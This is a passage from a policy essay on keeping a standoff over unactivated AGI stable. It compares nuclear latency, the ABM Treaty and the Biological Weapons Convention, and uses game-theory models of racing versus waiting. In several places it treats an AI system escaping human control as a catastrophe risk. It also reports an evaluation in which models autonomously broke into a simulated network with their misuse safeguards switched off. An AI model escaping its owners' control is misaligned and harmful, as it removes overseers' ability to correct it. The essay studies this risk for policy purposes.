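Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark are more sceptical. In a 2017 study quoted in the chapter, they concluded that latency "by itself provides few security benefits". The two findings may be compatible. If restraint brings benefits and racing brings trouble, the average effect across both kinds of programme could easily be close to zero. A related criticism in the chapter is that neither their study nor an earlier one by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach identifies the conditions under which latency deters.

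Fuhrmann's numbers also need some caution. Votes at the United Nations are very different from decisions about war. He coded what each latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals believed it was doing. He admits that even officials of one government often disagree about that, so he gives more weight to his case studies than to his statistics.

Fuhrmann thinks that latency, on balance, makes the bomb less likely, because a worried government can stop there instead of building a weapon. He adds that governments fully committed to building a weapon rarely turn back by choice. Iraq tried hard from 1981 to 1991, and only a war and intrusive inspections ended the attempt. Most apparent reversals involve states that had only been hedging.

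Asked in 2024 whether every state could step back to latency together, Fuhrmann said it would depend on what they feared. Many governments might be content with latency, but one that expected a sudden invasion would need to be within days of a bomb for latency to help. A stored AI system that starts in hours would be fast enough, but it would help only if it could do something to stop an invasion.

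### Japan

Japan is the best-known example of a state that has been able to build a nuclear weapon quickly for decades and has not done so. It has a large nuclear industry, including plants that can enrich uranium and separate plutonium, and it accepts international inspections. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could build a crude bomb within a year, and other estimates run from under six months to two years.

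Some Japanese officials have valued the option all the same. Fuhrmann quotes a former defence minister who called it a "tacit nuclear deterrent", and an unnamed defence official who thought Japan would start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit the country. But the United States has also promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo to repeat that promise. Japan's foreign minister, Taro Aso, then said his government was "absolutely not considering" nuclear arms, and gave her assurance as the reason.

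Fuhrmann regards American alliances as a major reason, though not the only one, why Japan, South Korea and West Germany stayed non-nuclear. An ally's nuclear capability also influences American commitments, since the United States tends to station more troops in an ally as it gets closer to being able to build a bomb. Fuhrmann says this is consistent with Tristan Volpe's research on how weaker states win concessions by threatening to build nuclear weapons. Japan's restraint has therefore been partly a bargain in which the United States has to keep providing military support.

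That bargain now looks less secure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) points out that a war over an ally threatens the ally's survival, and probably the aggressor's, but not the guarantor's, which makes the guarantor's threats hard to believe. Creedon (2026), in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that American enthusiasm for the role may be waning just as allies want more reassurance. *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that building nuclear weapons has become "a legitimate policy pursuit" in Japan. Still, Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, notes that few if any foreign observers believe Japan has a crash programme under way.

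Japan could do without nuclear weapons because an ally had them, but no state in the AI standoff would have an active AGI to protect Cassia with. Arland could promise to activate its AGI if Borovia attacked Cassia, but Waltz thought that a guarantee based on weapons nobody had built yet would "find no credit abroad". Drell and Jeanloz disagree and consider such a guarantee plausible and effective for nuclear weapons. Nobody has tried one. Arland could also protect Cassia with its existing nuclear weapons, as the United States protects Japan, but then the AI standoff would depend on those weapons.

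### A ban that allowed defensive research

Much like the standoff, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits weapons but permits defence. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, even though its staff also learn a good deal about anthrax as a weapon. The convention has no inspectors to check which purpose a laboratory serves.

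The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation, but they learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

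Some supporters of nuclear abolition still find the convention encouraging, because it shows that states can ban a weapon even when the technology behind it is widely available. Ford replies that the convention does little more than declare the weapons prohibited, and that nuclear powers would never disarm on those terms.

The ban survived the Soviet breach, which lasted for most of two decades, probably in part because the breach never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. Although the United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, it could still retaliate with thousands of nuclear warheads. An equally long secret AGI programme could do far more damage to the states that kept their word, if a lead in AGI is anywhere near as valuable as Aschenbrenner supposes. Borovia would also have a better cover story than Biopreparat had, because it could run the programme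 inside the organisation that operates its shield.

### How far the precedent carries over

| | Nuclear latency | Unactivated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild time | Days or weeks from stored parts, perhaps a year for Japan | Hours for a stored model, months for an untrained one |
| Visibility | Inspectors can monitor known plants, but a hidden lump of plutonium is easy to miss | Data centres are easy to see, stored models are not |
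| Copying | Designs can spread, but every bomb needs its own nuclear material | A copied model is complete, but needs chips to run |
| Usefulness in peacetime | The plants make reactor fuel, the bomb does no civilian work | The same AGI could do research, run factories and plan wars |
| Survivability | An attacker can break the chain of depots, factories and ports at many points | Copies are easy to hide, data centres and power stations are not |

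The main flaw in nuclear latency is that an attacker can hope to win before the victim is able to respond. A short rebuild time weakens that hope, but it also shortens Schelling's race to rearm. Governments that need a year to build a bomb have time to notice each other's preparations and negotiate, and perhaps to agree on the joint, inspected rearmament that Schelling mentions as a possible way out. If rebuilding took only hours, they would have to make their decisions in advance.

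Hidden copies would help Arland's weights survive an attack, but the chips that run the model can't be copied that way. Like plutonium, they are scarce and hard to make. Borovia would therefore aim at the data centres, and if Arland had only a few large ones, its stored AGI might survive without enough chips to run it. Arland could spread its chips over many small sites, but that would make them harder for its rivals to count.

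Restraint is also harder to demonstrate with AI. The benefits Fuhrmann found went to states that were not racing for a bomb. Japan can support its claim to be one of them by letting inspectors into its plants, but Arland has no equally good way to show that a busy data centre is only running its shield. If Borovia concludes that Arland is racing, Arland may face the suspicion and risk of attack that come with a weapons programme, even if it does not intend to activate anything.

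Nuclear weapons and AGI probably differ most in their peacetime use. Japan gives up very little by not assembling a bomb, because its reactors produce electricity either way and a finished warhead would earn it nothing. Each year that a government leaves an AGI switched off, it gives up whatever medicines, inventions and economic growth the system could have produced. Almost every state would therefore want AGI for purposes other than deterring AGI, and Ford observes that a rival's ability to rearm does little to restrain a state that wants nuclear weapons for some purpose other than deterring nuclear weapons.

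## When a defensive AI system threatens other states

Japan's nuclear plants give it no defence against attack, so its neighbours need to worry only about what it might build later. Arland's defensive AI system, by contrast, changes the military balance while it runs, even if Arland never activates AGI. Arland's government may want only to be safe, but Borovia's generals have to consider what Arland might do once it no longer feared their retaliation.

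The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma can be severe or almost absent, depending mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

### Jervis's four worlds

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy a neighbour's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Jervis argues that two rivals can probably avoid an arms race if a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence. He adds that a crisis can turn into a war neither side wanted if the side that strikes first does much better than the side that is attacked.

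Some defences, such as fortresses, clearly can't be used to invade another country. Most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. When states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by what it buys, and its neighbours get some warning if that changes.

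Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first | States still alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe at once |
| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but an aggressor may win | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

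Jervis thought most of history belonged in the top right of this table. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, largely because governments mistakenly expected whoever attacked first to win quickly. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If governments had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. Arland and Borovia could easily make a similar mistake, since nobody has fought a war between two advanced AI systems.

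Arland's system does several jobs, which belong in different parts of the table.

### A shield that helps the attacker

Suppose Borovia has 300 nuclear warheads. A first strike by Arland would destroy 80 percent of them and leave 60. Sixty warheads could wreck every large city in Arland, so Arland has a very good reason not to attack. Then Arland's AI system learns to guide interceptors so well that they stop 90 percent of incoming warheads. Of Borovia's remaining 60, only 6 now get through. In general, if a state has N warheads, a first strike destroys a share k of them and a shield stops a share s of the rest, the number that land is

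N × (1 − k) × (1 − s).

Without the shield, 60 warheads would hit Arland if it struck first and 300 if Borovia did, and either number would destroy the country. The shield cuts those numbers to 6 and 30. Six nuclear explosions would still be the worst disaster in Arland's history, but a government that already believes war is coming might decide that the country could survive them, and strike first.

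Borovia's planners can do the same arithmetic, and they won't be reassured that Arland built the shield to stop a stray missile from someone else. To land 60 warheads after a first strike, Borovia would now need 3,000, ten times as many as it has. It could build them, or move more of its warheads to submarines. It would be quicker and cheaper to plan to launch everything as soon as its radars show an attack, but then a faulty radar could start a nuclear war.

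Better surveillance makes the problem worse. If Arland's AI learns to track Borovia's mobile launchers, so that the first strike destroys 95 percent of the warheads instead of 80, only 15 survive and the shield lets one or two through. Arland could describe both the tracking and the interceptors as defensive, and neither requires AGI.

No existing shield could reliably stop 90 percent of a large nuclear attack. An attacker can add balloons that fly like warheads in space, which cost far less than interceptors. AI may help the defender tell warheads from balloons, but it can also help the attacker design better balloons. Missile attack probably still has the advantage on Jervis's test, which compares the cost of attack with the cost of defense.

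Jervis also points out that nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". If only the fear of retaliation keeps the peace, a missile that can only be used to retaliate is a defensive weapon. A shield over cities is offensive because it frees its owner to attack, but a shield over missile silos protects the power to retaliate and makes a first strike less attractive.

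### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Governments took some time to accept this reversal. At a summit in 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile shields would drive an arms race. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. Meanwhile, the United States was preparing to put several warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. This also made first strikes more tempting, because one missile could destroy several silos.

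In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which prohibited each from defending its whole territory. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. In 1974 they agreed to reduce the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and closed the site within months of completing it. Each government left its people exposed so that the other would not fear a first strike.

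The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the United States needed protection from terrorists and from hostile states with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russian planners had to consider what a larger American shield might do, even though Russia was not the stated target, and Fearon thinks this worry contributed to Russia's development of the Poseidon torpedo. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against attacks by major powers as well, which the treaty would have forbidden.

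A similar treaty for AI would be harder to write. Interceptors and their radars are large enough for satellites to count. When the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, American satellites photographed it, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. But satellites would not detect a software improvement that raised the share of warheads Arland's interceptors could stop from 50 percent to 90.

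### Whether AI could undo the second strike

In the missile example, Arland could destroy most of Borovia's warheads because it knew where they were. Real states try hard to hide theirs. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligent AI could find them with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, accept that he may be right but give several reasons for doubt. Nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple machines, and the first ones contained no computers. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and does not connect them to a network that a hacker could enter. Submarines are small and the ocean is very large, and physics limits how much useful information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. The systems that transmit launch orders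 may be easier to attack.

An attacker would also have to find nearly everything at once. If Borovia keeps four submarines at sea and Arland has a 95 percent chance of sinking each, independently of the others, Arland's chance of sinking all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. That leaves almost one chance in five that at least one submarine survives with dozens of warheads on board. But the chances might not be independent, because a new way of detecting submarines could expose all four together.

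Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, worry more about such a discovery. They work at or with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, and they argue mostly that AI could make discoveries much faster than states can change their nuclear forces. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. AI research could move particularly fast on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and they include new methods of identifying undersea vehicles among these problems. For code-breaking, another such problem, they compare a team of half a dozen experts, which might spend a million dollars on one promising idea, with AI agents, which can generate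 and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars.

This argument gives good reason not to assume that today's submarines will still be safe in 2070, but weaker reason to think that AI could soon make a first strike safe. A detection method that works in a simulation also has to work in the ocean. Arland would have to build the sensors and put them in the water, where Borovia might notice them. Fearon's objection that nobody could rehearse the whole attack also applies.

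Fear of a first strike could do great damage even if the strike would fail. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, but admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. Goldstein and Salib describe cruder precautions. A president who feared assassination by drone could give more people the authority to launch. A government could build a "dead hand", which launches automatically unless someone cancels it at regular intervals. A weaker state could hide a nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, causing a nuclear winter that would punish everyone. A missile shield couldn't prevent this, because the state wouldn't need to launch any missiles. All these precautions make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely, and Borovia might adopt them merely because it overestimated Arland's surveillance.

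A secure second strike also does less to protect other countries than to protect the state that has it. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to start a nuclear war over Ukraine was not believable. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win this kind of war more often, even if its rivals' arsenals remain intact. A good enough system short of AGI might have a similar but smaller effect. Arland and Borovia could then be quite safe from each other while Cassia, where their interests conflict and which has no nuclear weapons, became less safe.

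### Cyber defence and cyber attack

Finding the holes in a power grid takes the same skill whether Arland means to patch its own grid or break into Borovia's.

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. They did so without human help in every run they completed. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A model had first got through the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

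Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also lists the test's limits: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

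The missing safeguards matter a good deal for judging what a criminal could do with the public version, but much less here, because Arland would own its model and could remove any safeguards. The missing security team is a more serious limitation, because Borovia would have its own AI watching its networks, and five hours might be long enough to catch an intruder.

Arland could also run the same search on its own network for $50, but it would then have to close whatever holes it found. David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders fall behind at this second step. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began his argument with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can let an AI agent try things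 until something works. A hospital that lets an agent rewrite its systems may lose its patient records, so people have to approve each change and agree on when to shut the system down.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand security flaws in a single month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that many attackers were using software that security teams had developed to test their own defences. The weaknesses they exploited were all familiar, so better maintenance might have stopped many of the attacks.

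For now, cyber defence seems to fit Jervis's doubly dangerous world, because attackers probably have the advantage and Borovia cannot tell from the quality of Arland's cyber team whether it is meant for attack or defence.

### How the balance could shift

That may not last. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe conclude that in some kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a land war, for example, a small defending army leaves gaps along the border that an invader can slip through. If both armies grow, the invader can at first send more troops through the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough troops to close them.

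Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Arland and Borovia each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other, and Arland fixes whatever it finds. Borovia can use only the flaws that it has found and Arland has missed, and the expected number of these is

100 × p × (1 − p).

If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, Borovia has 9 it can use. At 50 percent it has 25, the most it can have. At 90 percent it has 9 again, and at 99 percent it has about 1. Better AI on both sides therefore makes Arland less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that.

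This suggests that if every state stopped improving its AI when attackers and defenders could each find about half of the flaws, they might be stopping at the point where attackers had the most flaws to exploit. Defenders would then have a security reason to keep improving their AI, but their rivals would have trouble telling whether this was their real reason or an excuse.

The model favors defenders in some ways, because it leaves out that programmers keep adding new flaws and users are slow to install repairs. One flaw may also be enough for an attacker. Even when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, Borovia has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that Arland missed. Both sides must find 99.9 percent to bring that chance down to about 10 percent. States also won't all invest equally. If Borovia finds 90 percent of the flaws in Cassia's software and Cassia finds only half,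 Borovia will know of 45 that Cassia missed.

### Defences that cannot attack

A mathematical proof that a program is free of some kind of flaw would protect Arland without giving it any way into Borovia. Ordinary testing looks for failures by running a program on many inputs, whereas formal verification proves that a particular failure cannot happen on any input within stated limits, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, the shared components programmers use to build larger programs.

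Such proofs suit peaceful rivals well. Arland can publish them, Borovia can check them on its own computers without trusting Arland, and hospitals in both countries can use the same safer library. A state that invests in proofs and repairs becomes more secure without making its neighbours less secure, as in Jervis's doubly stable world.

These proofs still cover only a small part of what a country needs to protect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply only to 239 test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) adds that a proof establishes only what its specification states. For example, a proof that a login program never crashes does not show that it rejects wrong passwords. Tolmach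 and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification, but the point is standard in the field.

During the project, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic and Theorem were trying to make the software safer, but a government in their position could keep such bugs secret for its own use. So even if Borovia welcomed Arland's published proofs, it might still fear the system that wrote them.

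Protection against disease divides in a similar way. Hospital monitoring, air filters and protective masks cannot infect anybody, and an early warning from Arland would help Borovia too, because epidemics cross borders. But if making a new disease is much easier than stopping one, as Barnett and Scher believe, harmless defences may not be enough. That would be the world in Jervis's table where peaceful states can recognise each other but an aggressor may still win.

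Vaccines are more ambiguous. If Arland secretly vaccinated its own people against a disease it had designed, it could attack more safely, as it could with the missile shield. Sharing its vaccines could ease that worry. Vaccine research can also hide a weapons programme, as it did in the Soviet Union under the Biological Weapons Convention. Countermeasures also need to be made quickly, and Generous and colleagues mention a distributed system for doing this. They doubt that governments will pay for it in advance, since governments have historically been reluctant to spend on threats that may never materialise.

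### Whether resilience could reassure a rival

In the AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller propose building national strategy around defences of this kind. They worry that governments will enter an all-out race if they believe in a large first-mover advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it could avoid disaster whoever was ahead.

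The idea of AI resilience draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Hardened silos and missile submarines allowed a government to survive an attack and then decide what to do, instead of launching at the first warning. AI resilience could have a similar effect. If Borovia's AGI could not shut down Arland's grid or cripple its data centres, Arland would have less reason to panic when Borovia pulled ahead, and Borovia would gain less by attacking. This would make a standoff more stable by reducing the first-mover advantage, without requiring either side to trust the other.

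Whether Arland's defences would reassure Borovia depends a great deal on what Arland buys. Spare transformers, backup generators and verified software threaten nobody. But "countering" enemy AI could mean guns that shoot down drones over Arland's own bases, or code hidden in Borovia's data centres, ready to disable them.

Even a defence that cannot attack anyone can worry a neighbour if it frees its owner to be aggressive elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer march in, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies. The forts made it harder for France to help its allies in the east. If Cassia depended on Borovia for protection, it might worry about Arland's resilience for the same reason.

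The larger problem is that Rideout sets no limit on American progress towards AGI, so China could reasonably see the United States as a rival that was harder to hurt and still racing to build it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), presents resilience as a core element of a competitive national AI strategy. That may be good advice for the United States, but it is unlikely to reassure China. Mazarr's proposed Resilient Equilibrium offers more reassurance because it adds mutual restraint.

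The naval agreements of 1922 combined defence with restraint in a similar way. Japan accepted a fleet of large warships only three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. This left Japan's fleet too small to threaten America far from home, and the American fleet without strong bases from which to attack Japan. In a comparable bargain, Arland might harden its grid as much as it liked but accept a limit on its number of interceptors, as the superpowers did in 1972. The naval bargain held for about a dozen years, until Japan, which wanted a larger fleet, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw.

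## When waiting is in every state's interest

A standoff over AGI would end, as the naval bargain did, once one government decided it would do better by leaving. That decision depends mostly on how much the government would gain by getting AGI first, and on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be.

People who think activation is inevitable usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. On this view, Arland would activate its system to win if Borovia waited, and to avoid losing if Borovia activated. Grace (2026) disputes this in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in *Fortune* (2026), think AI competition is more like a stag hunt, since countries can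 gain more by working together than alone.

### The stag hunt model

The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can produce either game, depending on the numbers. If no state builds superintelligence, nothing changes and every state gets 0. A state that builds it first and keeps control gains W at the other's expense, so the other gets −W. With probability q, the winner loses control and both states lose d in the catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Building in this model includes turning the system on, so it corresponds to activation in the standoff.

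Arland's average payoffs are then:

| | Borovia waits | Borovia activates |
|---|---|---|
| **Arland waits** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qd |
| **Arland activates** | (1 − q)W − qd | −qd |

In the bottom right cell, Arland is as likely to win as to lose, so W and −W cancel and only the risk of catastrophe is left.

Joint waiting is an equilibrium if activating alone is worth less than 0. That requires qd to be greater than (1 − q)W, which rearranges to

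q > W / (W + d).

If winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is below 10 percent, and the standoff collapses. Above that threshold it is a stag hunt, and a state that trusts its rival to wait has no reason to activate its system.

The essay uses this result to dispute Hunter Ash's threshold of 50 percent, which is correct only if d equals W, meaning that losing control of a superintelligence is exactly as bad as winning the race is good. If losing control is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. But they run companies, and their estimates don't show what the US and Chinese governments believe.

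### How sure a state has to be of its rival

The threshold does not depend on how much a state would lose by coming second. The essay correctly concludes that Ash's fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear still matters, because a stag hunt has a second equilibrium in which every state activates its system.

If Borovia is going to activate anyway, Arland faces the risk of catastrophe q whatever it does, so that risk cancels out when Arland compares activating with waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) centres on this effect. Arland may as well compete for the prize in that case, so before it decides to wait, it has to estimate the probability p that Borovia will wait too.

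Activating improves Arland's position by W if nothing goes wrong, whatever Borovia does. If Borovia waits, Arland moves from 0 to W, and if Borovia activates, it moves from −W to an average of 0. But activating adds to the danger only if Borovia would otherwise have waited. Arland should therefore wait if p × q × d is greater than (1 − q) × W, or

p > (1 − q)W / (qd).

With W = 1 and d = 9, this gives:

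| Risk of catastrophe | Arland activates alone | Both activate | Arland waits, Borovia activates | How sure Arland must be that Borovia will wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | No level is enough |
| 12% | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 | 81% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% |

When the risk is 12 percent, joint waiting is a weak equilibrium. Arland would lose only 0.20 by activating if Borovia waits, but 0.88 by waiting if Borovia activates, so a one-in-five chance that Borovia will activate is enough to make Arland activate too. Once the risk is above about 18 percent, Arland should wait even if it thinks Borovia is equally likely to activate or wait.

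If Arland would lose 3 instead of 1 by coming second, because the winner would occupy it rather than just outsell it, the required confidence rises from 81 to 90 percent at the lower risk and from 44 to 62 percent at the higher one. Ash's fear of losing therefore makes the equilibrium much harder to maintain, but doesn't eliminate it.

States could work in the other direction by agreeing to share the prize. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that, before either knows who will win, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power to a 20 percent chance of all of it. A deal that halved both W and the loser's loss would halve the required confidence, from 81 percent to 41 percent. But once the winner had a superintelligence, it would have no incentive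 to keep its promise.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also arrive at a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma", but by a different argument. They start with the beliefs of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these beliefs imply that a race would be extremely dangerous.

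If Borovia believes that Arland is about to gain the power to disarm it, Borovia has reason to attack Arland's data centres first. A system that can defeat the armies of great powers also threatens its owner if the owner loses control of it. Even if the system works perfectly, the few people who command it could overthrow their own government, so a president might hesitate to build it if a general would control it. This last danger is easy to miss in the stag hunt model, which treats each state as a single player.

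In a trust dilemma, a state needs only enough confidence that its rival will wait, so Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. Their payoff table appears to have two entries swapped. If we correct it to fit their text, each state gets 10 if both wait and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so a state should wait if it thinks p is above about 11 percent.

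That threshold is very low because of the choice of 10. Another example in the same paper gives a much higher one. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America holds back. If the United States considers losing control and being dominated by China equally bad, it should build, because it would need to be more than 90 percent sure of China's restraint to justify holding back. A government can't work out from the logic of the trust dilemma alone which of these examples matches its own situation.

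### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Much of the disagreement between models comes from their different values of d. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe player loses only its own winnings in a disaster. Always playing safe is an equilibrium only if the risk of disaster is at least 51.5 percent, and always playing unsafe remains one until the risk exceeds 92.1 percent. These thresholds are very high because no player can lose more than the prize.

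Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns each state a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for control over the future, which two evenly matched racers would share. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. After deductions for costs, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each state and a race is worth 1.0, but advancing alone is worth 3.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause fails unless the two monitor each other. With the same formulas, however, the pause would hold without monitoring if survival were worth more than 8. Gan admits that no evidence guides either value.

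One reader of the stag hunt essay objected that W might be as large as d, because an early superintelligence could let an ageing leader live more or less forever. The author replied that government leaders are not thinking about life extension. That may be true now, but the reader expects them to start at about the time they start taking extinction seriously. This is quite plausible, since both ideas follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

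The model also assumes that waiting does no harm. Bostrom would object that people keep dying of diseases that AGI could cure. If each state loses b by waiting, the threshold rises to (W + b)/(W + d). With the usual numbers, a loss from waiting half as large as the prize raises the threshold from 10 percent to 15 percent, and a loss equal to the prize raises it to 20 percent.

The model assumes that the first superintelligence can stop all later ones. This makes waiting less attractive, because only the winner's mistakes then matter. In the discussion below the essay, its author concedes that the game changes if a loser's uncontrolled AI can also cause a catastrophe. In the extreme case where it always does, a second activation adds a second, independent chance of disaster. Arland would then do better by waiting *even if Borovia activated*, provided that q was above W/d, or about 11 percent.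 At a risk of 12 percent, Arland would therefore no longer need to be 81 percent sure that Borovia would wait.

Ash and Aschenbrenner are so afraid of coming second because they think the first superintelligence can suppress the rest. If they are wrong, a state gains less by being first, and joining a race that a rival has already started may only make things worse.

### From two states to every state

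If Arland has more than one rival, it has to be confident that all of them will wait. If one defector is enough to end the standoff, and Arland has nine rivals that decide independently, the probability that all nine wait is the ninth power of the probability that each one does. At a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, Arland must be 81 percent sure of the whole group, which requires being about 98 percent sure of each member. At a 20 percent risk, it must be 44 percent sure of the group, which requires being 91 percent sure of each member. If every other member of the United Nations could build AGI, Arland would have to be 99.9 percent sure of each one at a 12 percent risk.

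This calculation treats the nine as a single rival that waits only if all of them do. That slightly overstates how confident Arland must be that they will wait, because the more states have already activated, the smaller Arland's chance of winning by joining them. The calculation also assumes that the nine decide independently, which is doubtful. Governments watch the same tests and read the same intelligence about each other, so they may tend to wait together or activate together. If their decisions were perfectly linked, 81 percent confidence that one would wait would be enough for all nine, but one frightening piece of news could also lead them all to activate at once.

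States will also disagree about the danger. If Arland puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and Borovia puts it at 5, Borovia faces a prisoner's dilemma and will activate its system whatever Arland does. If Arland knows this, it will activate too, although it believes the risk is twice the level at which waiting makes sense. Joint restraint therefore requires each state to judge that restraint is in its own interest. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attaches the same condition to its claim that states would prefer restraint to a race they might lose.

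The government with the lowest estimate of the risk therefore decides for everyone. If the true risk is 15 percent, and each of ten governments independently has a one-in-ten chance of estimating it at below 10 percent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Arland might do more for its own safety by sending Borovia its research on how AI systems escape control than by promising again to wait.

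### Leaders, laggards and bystanders

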